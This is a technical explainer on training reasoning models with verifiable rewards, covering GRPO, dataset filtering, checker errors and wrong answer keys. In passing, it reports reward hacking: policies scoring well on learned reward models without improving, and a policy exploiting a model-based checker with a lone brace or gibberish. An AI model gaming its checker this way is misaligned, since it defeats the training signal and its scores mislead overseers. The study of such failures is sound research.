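# Training reasoning models only on problems with verifiable answers: the case for excluding synthetic, unlabelled and test-set examples

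## How reinforcement learning uses answer keys

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, a program compares its final answer with a stored one, and the training procedure makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Many of the problems are mathematical, because many mathematical questions have a number or a short expression as their answer. Developers also use logic puzzles and programming tasks, where a computer tests the model's code by running it.

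Because the method depends heavily on the answer key, many teams are strict about which problems they use. They drop problems whose answers no program can check, model-written problems whose answers nobody has vetted, and problems that also appear in the tests used to measure progress. Each exclusion shrinks the training set, often by a lot, so it matters whether the reasons for it are sound.

### One training step

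Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) introduced MATH, a dataset of problems from high-school competitions. In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the policy must find how many different groups of two marbles he can choose. The stored answer is 7: one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colours. Training on this problem goes as follows.

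1. The policy writes a group of complete attempts, say eight. It draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from probabilities it has computed, so the attempts differ. Each attempt is a *sampled response*, or rollout.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response. The prompt usually tells the model to put that answer in a marked box, so the program knows where to look.
3. A *checker*, which many papers call a verifier, compares the extracted answer with the *reference answer* stored alongside the problem. Papers also call the reference answer the ground truth, gold answer or label. The checker should treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same.
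4. A response that matches gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the tokens of rewarded responses become more likely and those of unrewarded responses less likely.

Suppose that two of the eight responses end in 7, the correct answer. Four end in 15 because they treat the yellow marbles as distinct, and two end in 6 because they leave out the yellow pair. The two correct responses get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The checker looks only at the boxed answer, so a solution that reaches the right result through wrong reasoning passes as correct, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) noted in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

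### From rewards to an update

The usual algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect, and that model is often about as large as the policy itself. GRPO does without it and scores each response against the others for the same problem. The score, called the *advantage*, is

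Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group. For the marbles, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G for k correct responses out of G, which here gives √12/8 = 0.433. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other outcomes for a group of eight look like this:

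| Correct responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no update | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no update | no update |

Training strongly raises the probability of a rare correct response and lowers that of a rare incorrect one just as strongly. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced too. As safeguards, the algorithm limits how much any single update can change the probabilities and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

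The first and last rows of the table matter for choosing problems. If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the rewards produce no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved more generally that with rewards of 0 and 1, and leaving the two safeguards aside, the update for one problem equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast between its correct and incorrect responses. This multiplier is largest for an evenly split group and zero for a unanimous one.

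Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G responses is all correct or all incorrect with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For eight responses, that is under 1% when p is one half, but about 66% when p is 5%. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) assembled about 250,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 of them, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would yield no update. The figure would change with a stronger or weaker policy, but even a flawless answer key is no use on a problem the policy never solves or always solves. A variant called DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples more problems to replace them. Another, Dr. GRPO, still subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which reduces the relative weight of very easy and very hard problems.

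### Measuring the result

Researchers measure what training has achieved by comparing the trained policy with the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning. A base model may come straight from pretraining, the initial phase in which it learns to predict large amounts of text, or it may have had further training on instructions and worked solutions.

The commonest score is *pass@1*, the share of problems the model solves in one attempt. Because a single attempt depends on luck, evaluators usually draw several responses per problem and average them. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and compute

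pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked from the n are all wrong. With two correct marble solutions out of eight, pass@1 is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25, while pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

Pass@1 and pass@k can differ widely. The code-writing model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. A rise in pass@1 may therefore mean only that the model more reliably produces answers it could already produce occasionally. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early case in which reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the model's majority vote over many responses but left pass@k unchanged.

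Scores also depend on keeping two sets of problems apart. The *training split* holds the problems the model practises on, and the *test split* holds problems kept back for measurement. Four collections recur throughout the research:

- MATH has 12,500 competition problems with worked solutions and boxed answers, which its makers divided into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH test split. It exists because Lightman and colleagues moved the other 4,500 test problems into their training data.
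- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a hard competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number; researchers cite it by year, as in AIME 2024.
- NuminaMath gathers roughly 860,000 problems from nine sources, including Chinese school exams, olympiads, a web forum and some machine-written sets.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) traces which datasets borrow from which and shows that many later training sets draw on NuminaMath. MATH now circulates with two train-test splits. The larger training set has 12,000 problems, including 4,500 of the 5,000 original test problems, so only the remaining 500, known as MATH-500, are a fair test for a model trained on it.

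### How the method spread

The name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of training. It used PPO, with a fixed reward for a correct answer and none otherwise. About half of its roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems from the training splits of MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The gains were modest. The smaller of its two main models improved from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH and from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K.

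A much larger result a few months later made the method common. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and a sister model, R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no worked solutions in between. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question. Fixed rules determined the rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models (neural networks trained to score responses) for the reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies learn to score well with such models without getting better at the task.

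DeepSeek published the procedure but not the training problems, so other groups had to assemble their own. Within months, Zhang and colleagues listed sixteen open datasets for this kind of training, ranging from about 1,000 examples to 773,000. By October 2026, most open reasoning models used the method. That month, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in checkers.

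### The rule and the argument for it

As these groups built their datasets, they developed a filtering rule. The rule was to train only on problems with a reference answer that a program can check, to leave out synthetic problems (those that a model or program wrote or altered) unless someone had vetted the answers, and to remove anything that overlapped with the tests.

Albalak and colleagues, for example, required every problem in Big-Math to have a single correct answer that is hard to guess and in closed form, such as a number or formula. They started from 643,374 problems and kept about 204,000, then added 47,000 multiple-choice questions rewritten to require a full answer. They searched the data for problems from two test sets and removed them. They also left out two machine-written parts of NuminaMath, reasoning that nobody had evaluated those parts separately and so their quality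 was unknown.

The objection to synthetic problems is more that their answers are unvetted than that a machine wrote them. Albalak and colleagues kept 83,215 problems from Orca-Math, a synthetic set that an earlier study had used successfully. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly excluded proofs from its mathematics data, because their correctness is hard to determine, but its logic data included computer-generated puzzles that a program could grade.

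The case for the rule rests on five premises.

1. The update strengthens whatever earns the reward. Nothing in the GRPO formula refers to truth; it contains only rewards. Gupta and Joshi put the point in terms of the checker: GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including *false positives*, wrong responses that it rewards by mistake.

2. If the reference answer is correct and a program can compare answers reliably, reward tracks correctness. Strengthening rewarded responses then amounts to strengthening correct ones.

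3. For many synthetic problems, nobody knows how accurate the stored answers are. A wrong one does more than waste a problem. If the stored answer to the marble question were 15, the four responses that treat the yellow marbles as distinct would each get an advantage of +1, and the two correct responses would each get −1.

4. Without a reference answer, the reward has to come from a proxy, and a wrong answer can satisfy a proxy. One popular proxy is the *majority-vote label*, the commonest answer among the policy's own responses. In the marble example that label is again 15, and the update is exactly as harmful as with the wrong key. Another is the opinion of a second model, which the policy may learn to please by other means than being right.

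5. Overlap between training problems and test problems makes gains unreadable. A higher score could then reflect better reasoning or memory of particular questions, and the score alone cannot separate the two. This premise concerns measurement. A leaked test problem with a correct key may be perfectly good training material, and a team that never reported a score on that test would have no reason to remove it.

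Even if all five are true, the rule does not quite follow. Any filter strict enough to catch bad problems also removes some sound ones, so the rule is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is greater than the value of what it discards. As a rough screen for wrong keys, Albalak and colleagues dropped any problem from most of their sources if neither of two language models ever produced the stored answer. They acknowledged that some of the discarded problems very probably had correct answers and were just too hard for the models.

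## What makes an answer verifiable

The filtering rule begins by admitting only problems with an answer that a program can check. Researchers often call such a problem verifiable, as if this were a fact about the problem alone. It depends just as much on the reference answer stored with the problem and on the checker that compares answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, accordingly write the checker as a function of three texts:

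ψ(x, y, y_ref) = 1 if y is equivalent to y_ref given x, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the problem, y the policy's answer and y_ref the reference answer. The words "given x" matter because, as *AutoVerifier* (2026) notes, whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question and on the scoring criterion. Most teams use rule-based checkers, which compare the two answers by hand-written rules, usually without looking at the problem. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give a trigonometry problem that asks for an angle. The stored answer was π/4, a model answered 45°, and the checker marked it wrong. A checker can also accept a wrong answer. The fractions 12/36 and 1/3 are equal, but 12/36 is wrong if the problem asks for lowest terms.

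An answer is verifiable if the checker accepts the correct responses a policy is likely to write and rejects the wrong ones. This can fail when a vague problem has several right answers. It can also fail when the reference answer is incomplete, even if the problem is clear and the checker is good. For example, the reference answer for a quadratic equation might include only one of its two roots.

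### Big-Math's criteria and filters

Albalak and colleagues set three criteria for Big-Math problems. Two of them, a single correct answer and a closed form, make answers easier to check. The third, that a problem be open-ended, has little to do with checking and instead makes the answer hard to guess. A multiple-choice answer is very easy to check because it is one letter, but a match is weak evidence of correct reasoning. Suppose a policy picks among four options at random. In a group of eight responses, the most likely result is two correct answers, and each would get the same advantage of +1.73 as a correct solution to the marble problem, although nothing in its reasoning led to the answer. Only about 10% of such groups would be all correct or all wrong and so produce no update.

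Albalak and colleagues first cleaned each source separately, removing, among other things, near-identical problems, problems that relied on a diagram, and NuminaMath solutions that did not contain exactly one boxed answer. This left 463,426 of 643,374 problems. They then ran eleven more filters over the whole collection. The table shows how many problems matched each question-type filter and which source supplied the most matches.

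| Question type | Items matched | Largest source |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 117,018 | Chinese school exams (96,804) |
| Several parts | 87,984 | Chinese school exams (38,625) |
| Proof | 40,509 | Olympiads (30,357) |
| Yes or no | 5,375 | Olympiads (4,615) |
| True or false | 949 | Chinese school exams (420) |

One item can match several filters, so these figures do not add up to the number of problems removed.

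For each type, Albalak and colleagues searched for text patterns and also prompted a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. To find multiple-choice questions, they deleted strings such as "rectangle ABCD", which would cause false matches, and then searched for A, B, C and D in order. To find proofs, they searched for "prove that" or "a proof". They tuned the prompts by reading 100 items that the model had flagged and 100 that it had not, adding difficult mistakes to the prompt as examples, and repeating this until the model identified over 98% of the unwanted items.

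This kind of tuning prioritises removing bad problems over keeping good ones. The two methods' results also differed widely. The pattern search for multi-part questions removed about 14,000 more problems from Orca-Math than the language model did, while the language model removed about 10,000 more proofs than the pattern search. Albalak and colleagues described their filters as deliberately stricter than necessary and thought better ones might restore thousands of problems.

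Four invented problems show how the filters work. Assume that one of the models used for screening can reach each stored answer.

| Problem | Stored answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest number of coins that makes 85p from 20p and 5p coins. | 5 | Passes |
| Which number is prime? (A) 51 (B) 57 (C) 59 (D) 87 | C | Matches the multiple-choice filter |
| Prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. | A written argument | Matches the proof filter |
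| Find all real x with x² < 9. | −3 < x < 3 | Passes |

The rule is meant for problems like the coin problem. The proof has no short answer to compare, and checking a proof takes other methods. The inequality meets all three criteria but is harder to check, because a policy could correctly answer (−3, 3), |x| < 3, or "all numbers strictly between −3 and 3". Whether those answers earn a reward depends on the checker. In another problem (−3, 3) would be a point in the plane, so a checker that isn't given the problem cannot determine which meaning applies.

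Without its options, a multiple-choice question such as "Which of these numbers is prime?" has infinitely many correct answers. It has to be dropped unless somebody rewrites it, which is not always possible. A question such as "What is 17² − 15²?" can be used without its four options because the answer is still 64.

Albalak and colleagues tried to make items of this second kind usable with a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B. The model extracted the key facts from each question and rewrote it without options. It then rejected rewrites that lost or added information and those that still allowed only a few possible answers, as the prime-number question would if it kept its list. This left 88,983 rewritten questions. The team kept those that a model had solved at least once and that the smaller of two test models did not always solve. After a second pass through the general filters, 47,010 remained,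 about 40% of the items that had matched the multiple-choice filter. They make up almost a fifth of the final 251,122 problems.

The team made no such attempt with multi-part questions because they considered how to reward a partly correct response to be still an open research question. Comparing two numbers in one answer would not be hard, so the exclusion largely reflects the convenience of a single yes-or-no reward.

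### Later recipes

Other teams adopted similar exclusions and added some that concern only the checker. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, drew on NuminaMath and DeepScaleR, an open collection with many competition problems. Like Albalak and colleagues, they excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false, multi-part and proof questions, but they also excluded any question with an overly long or complex answer. A long formula can be well defined and have only one correct value, but it is a bad training answer because a rule-based checker may fail to recognise it in another form.

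They also used DeepSeek-R1 to screen for wrong answer keys. The model attempted each problem up to eight times, and a problem stayed only if the majority answer matched the stored one. When people inspected problems that the model consistently failed, they often found ambiguous wording or scanning errors. About 49,000 problems passed all the filters, some of which removed easy problems.

These restrictions made checking very fast. The rule-based checker took about 3.9 seconds to check 1,024 mathematical answers, while running tests on 1,024 programs took about 552 seconds. Because of this gap, Chen, Yang and colleagues decided to train on mathematics and code separately.

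Teams differ more over whether to drop multiple-choice questions or convert them. According to *MIROMIND-M1* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the Synthetic-1 team, which built a large open set of problems with worked solutions, used a language model to rewrite multiple-choice questions from NuminaMath and dropped those without an automatically checkable answer. Li, Xiao and colleagues settled on 62,000 problems for reinforcement learning and released an improved checker with the data.

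In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced about 1.45 million training examples to their origins. They found that an early dataset, Eurus-2-RL-Data, contained NuminaMath multiple-choice questions that had been converted into open-ended ones, and that many later datasets inherited the converted versions. A team that downloads one of those datasets may be training on rewritten questions without having chosen to.

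### Testing the case against multiple choice

The argument about guessing is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much harm multiple-choice questions do. Huang, Liu and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, for 500 steps on problems from one source, with and without the multiple-choice format, then repeated the comparison with a second source. They describe converting the questions into open-ended ones, but their results table labels the runs "w/o mcq", which could also mean that they removed the questions.

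The average score over seven mathematics tests rose in both comparisons:

| Training source | With multiple choice | Without | Test with the largest gain | Average gain on the other six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 14.2 | 14.8 | AIME 2024: 5.3 to 9.4 | 0.03 |
| AMC and AIME problems | 15.0 | 16.4 | AMC 2023: 36.8 to 46.0 | 0.12 |

The AMC is a series of American school competitions that feeds into AIME. The last column, which follows from the individual scores, weakens the result a lot. In each comparison, almost all of the gain comes from one small test, and a different one each time. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so a rise of 4.1 percentage points there is little more than one question. On AIME 2025, the model trained on olympiad problems scored 3.3 without multiple choice, down from 5.2 with it.

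Huang, Liu and colleagues averaged 32 responses per question on the smaller tests, but this does not measure how much the result would change if they trained the same model again, and they reported no repeat runs. When they trained this small model on six different complete datasets, the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.59, so a gain of 0.6 is about as large as the ordinary difference between datasets.

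The larger gain came from the source with more multiple-choice problems to remove, which favours the argument. In the versions of these sources that Albalak and colleagues filtered, about 73% of the AMC and AIME problems were multiple choice, against about 8% of the olympiad problems. With only two comparisons, though, the pattern could easily be chance. The experiment is weak evidence that dropping the format helps, although it gives no sign that doing so hurts.

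### Correct answers that checkers reject

Once a problem has passed the filters, the checker still has to recognise correct responses to it. A *false negative* is a correct response that gets no reward. A checker's *precision* is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of correct responses that it accepts.

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. The figures come from Huang, Zeng and colleagues, who sampled 1,000 problems from each of four datasets and collected responses from several models. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table shows recall for three widely used checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model,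 DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The survey's range of 0.86 to 0.93 covers the three checkers' averages over the four mathematics datasets. The lowest score behind those averages was 0.78, where the checker rejected more than one correct answer in five. Verl does worst because it mostly compares strings of characters, while the other two interpret mathematical notation. All three do badly on the science questions, which range from physics to finance and have more varied answers. Even there, precision stayed at 0.98 or above, so an accepted answer was almost always right.

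Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that strong models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult for rules to compare. If so, a checker that works well at the start of training may become less reliable as the policy improves.

Xu and colleagues generated four responses to each problem in Big-Math and collected about 226,000 that had a boxed answer but failed a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier. Two language models judged 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, to be correct. The team read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models' verdict on only one.

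This figure is a share of rejected responses, although the abstract of *TinyV* presents it as a share of all responses. There were four responses to each of some 250,000 problems, or about a million in total, so the checker wrongly rejected roughly 9% of them. That is consistent with the recall that Huang, Zeng and colleagues measured.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the reference or the response. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval instead of an inequality. A policy might answer the invented problem about x² < 9 in any of these forms. More than half of the rejected responses to the Chinese school problems were correct.

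### Settings of the same checker

Checkers with the same name can have different error rates. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers without model responses by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as by adding a space or using a different command for a fraction in LaTeX, the notation for typesetting mathematics. Any rejection of such a rewrite is certainly a mistake, so nobody has to judge it.

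| Checker | Rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% |
| Cascade of exact, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% |

The last two rows show the same library with different settings, which gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the default setting's failures. For example, it accepted ½ written in LaTeX but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, but every verdict it did return was correct.

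Xin also found a false positive that would be hard to notice in an average. The cascade allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, which is sensible for rounded decimals but means that it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. In Xin's test, it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. On problems that ask for an exact count, the cascade could therefore reward a wrong answer merely because the count is large.

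These percentages do not estimate how often a checker errs in training, because Xin measured neither model responses nor training runs, and real models may seldom put a full stop inside the answer box. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, although leaving them out changed the scores by less than eight points. The ranking is also not an entirely fair comparison, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting within its intended scope. But these limitations do not easily explain the disagreement between two settings of one library. Because of that disagreement, a reader cannot tell from a statement such as "we used Math-Verify" which answers earned a reward.

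Chen, Yang and colleagues reported the exact versions of the two software libraries behind their checker and called that configuration crucial for judging accurately whether answers are equivalent. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report (2025)* describes how the team compared several checkers on real responses, partly by hand, before training. The team chose Math-Verify but warned that it could still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

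### Why teams accept this kind of error

Many teams knowingly use checkers that reject some correct answers. The marble example, where two of the eight responses were correct, shows why. If the checker wrongly rejects one of them, the other gets an advantage of +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as each wrong response, so the update still favours the right answer. If the checker rejects both, all eight responses get the same reward and the problem is wasted, but the policy learns nothing false.

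If the checker instead accepts the four responses that end in 15 as well as the two correct ones, all six get +0.58, so the update strengthens twice as many wrong responses as right ones. The policy will then produce 15 more often and be rewarded for it more often, which strengthens the error further.

A policy can also exploit checker errors that have nothing to do with mathematics. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues used a language model they had trained as a checker, the policy learned to earn rewards by outputting a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they survey that false positives do more damage than false negatives when the total of the two error rates is held fixed. They think it is sound to choose rules because rules are hard to exploit, but add that replacing them with a model-based checker is dangerous only if the policy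 can learn to trigger the checker's mistakes.

False negatives still do harm, and they affect some problems more than others. A checker that cannot parse intervals will reject nearly every correct answer to certain problems and almost none to others. If the team also uses that checker to screen its data, the filter will delete problems whose correct answers always fail, because they will seem either to be unsolvable or to have a wrong answer key. The dataset then drifts towards problems whose answers the checker can parse easily.

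*Reasoning over mathematical objects (2026)* compares models trained with rule-based and model-based checkers and finds that a strong model-based checker becomes highly important when answers are harder to verify. The choice of checker mattered less for DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers. Even there, Huang, Zeng and colleagues gained 2.3 points on average across six tests by using a small language model to recheck the answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

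Xu and colleagues tested the effect of training only on problems whose answers are easy to check. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 such problems from DeepScaleR, and another on 5,000 Big-Math problems chosen because a rule-based checker had rejected correct answers to them. Both copies got their rewards from the same checker. On 250 test problems with hard-to-check answers, the copy trained on easily checked problems scored 53.0% and the other scored 58.6%. For a version of the model specialised in mathematics, the scores were 55.8% and 62.7%.

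Training on easy-to-check problems did not hurt performance on standard tests. The first pair of models scored 72.6% and 72.4% on MATH-500, and in the specialised pair the DeepScaleR model led by eight points on AMC problems. Practice with awkward answers may not fully explain the second copy's advantage on them. Half of the 250 test problems came from Big-Math, as did that copy's training problems, so it may have benefited from familiarity with the source.

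## Wrong reference answers

A checker that works perfectly can still reward wrong responses if the reference answer is wrong. If the stored answer to the marble problem is 15 instead of 7, the checker will reject every response that ends in 7. The filters described so far mostly test whether an answer is checkable, meaning that a program can recognise it in any reasonable form, rather than whether it solves the problem.

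Even widely used datasets contain wrong reference answers and labels. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which marks each step of a mathematical solution as right or wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much wrong reference answers matter. One group reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and its model lost less than four points on MATH-500. Another group trained a related model using only incorrect reference answers. That model lost nine points, and the group called noisy data "destructive". The two groups studied different kinds of error, and a short derivation shows why this difference might matter.

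### Random errors in the reward

Suppose a checker makes mistakes at random. It rewards a wrong response with probability a, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability b, the false-negative rate. On average a correct response then earns 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. The gap between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong responses (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (b = 0.2), a correct response earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.7. A perfect checker has a J of 1.

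GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only J, the gap between the average rewards for correct and wrong responses, matters. If the policy answers wrongly with probability p, the mean reward is (1 − b) − Jp. After subtraction, correct responses average Jp and wrong ones −J(1 − p). For the marbles, where p is 0.75, these values are 0.525 and −0.175, which are 70% of what they would be with a perfect checker. Dividing by the standard deviation, which rises from 0.433 to 0.447, gives average advantages in a large group of +1.18 and −0.39 instead of +1.73 and −0.58. The update is weaker, but it still favours the right answer.

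Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens over many such updates. In the simplest version of their model, the probability of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J sets the direction.

- If J is above zero, the wrong answers die out. Noise only slows this down, and at J = 0.5 training needs roughly twice as many steps.
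- If J is zero, correct and wrong responses earn the same on average, and the policy drifts without improving.
- If J is below zero, wrong responses earn more, and accuracy falls towards zero.

The title comes from the first case, in which noise changes the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome, or fate. That conclusion holds only if errors depend solely on whether the response is correct. It also fails if training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference copy, as GRPO often does. The policy then settles at an intermediate accuracy that depends on J, and longer training does not raise that accuracy.

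Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. They averaged five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
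| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory at every noise level. Training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind, so, as Rad and colleagues say, the experiment does not show that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged.

The two runs at J = 0.3 differ because the update depends on J/σ, not just J. With only false negatives, a policy that is right 13% of the time earns a reward about 4% of the time, so rewards vary little, σ is small, and J/σ is about 1.6. With only false positives, the same policy earns a reward 74% of the time, and J/σ is about 0.7. The difference is smaller in real groups of eight, because when rewards are rare, every response in many groups gets the same reward. Rad and colleagues link the result to how fast errors disappear late in training. By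 their own formulas, however, the run without false negatives should then have done better, and it did worse.

### How a wrong key differs

A wrong reference answer produces systematic errors. No correct response to that problem is rewarded, so b is 1. Wrong responses are rewarded only if they match the reference answer, so a is the share, m, of wrong responses that do. For that problem, J = 1 − m − 1 = −m, which is never positive.

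With the eight marble responses (two 7s, four 15s and two 6s), different keys give these values:

| Stored answer | Responses rewarded | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The key 12 only wastes computation, since all eight responses get the same reward. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a key inactive, and calls a wrong key active if the policy sometimes produces the matching answer. Whether a wrong key is active depends on the policy as well as the key, so it can change during training.

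If a share f of the keys is wrong, the average J over the whole dataset is (1 − f) − fm. With m at 0.67, this stays positive until 60% of the keys are wrong. If the errors were random, a positive average would mean slow learning at worst. Wrong keys can do more harm because each one causes the same grading error every time its problem comes up, whereas a random error on one visit will often be offset on the next. Wrong keys may also share a cause. If many of them come from treating identical objects as distinct, training rewards that mistake across many problems.

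Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of wrong key by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems. The inactive keys were strings that the model was unlikely to write, and the active keys were wrong answers that it had just produced. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests. The untrained model scored 24.8.

| Share of wrong keys | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
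| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Active keys gave worse results than inactive ones at every level, and at 90% they left the model below its starting point. This fits the formula, in which the average J at 90% is negative once more than about 11% of wrong responses match the key. But between 30% and 70%, the two kinds differ by less than two points. Raising the share of inactive keys from 10% to 30% cut the usable problems from 720 to 560 and lowered the score by 5.8 points, while going from 560 to 80 lowered it by only another 2.5. Lost data alone is unlikely to produce that pattern, so chance differences between runs may be large.

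The gap was wider on three tests outside mathematics. With half the keys wrong, the model averaged 57.2 after training with inactive keys and 49.1 after training with active ones.

### Flipping rewards on whole questions

The best-known evidence that wrong rewards do little harm comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on mathematics problems from a set of 57,000. For a random share of questions, they reversed the reward for every response, giving correct responses 0 and wrong ones 1. Reversing a share f of the questions gives an average J of 1 − 2f.

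The model started at about 5% on MATH-500. It peaked at 75.85% without flips and at 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. At a 50% flip rate, where J is zero, training collapsed. Lower flip rates gave results close to the run without flips.

A loss of 3.8 points is small beside a rise of 67, but large beside the part of that rise that depended on correct answers. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases, such as "we know that" and "let me check", with a penalty for repetition. This model peaked at 70.21% before its responses grew so long that they ran out of space. Most of the rise from 5% therefore required no information about which answers were right. Correct rewards added a further 5.6 points, and flipping the rewards for 40% of questions removed 3.8 of them.

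The tolerance also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-3B tolerated noise about as well as the 7B model, but Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

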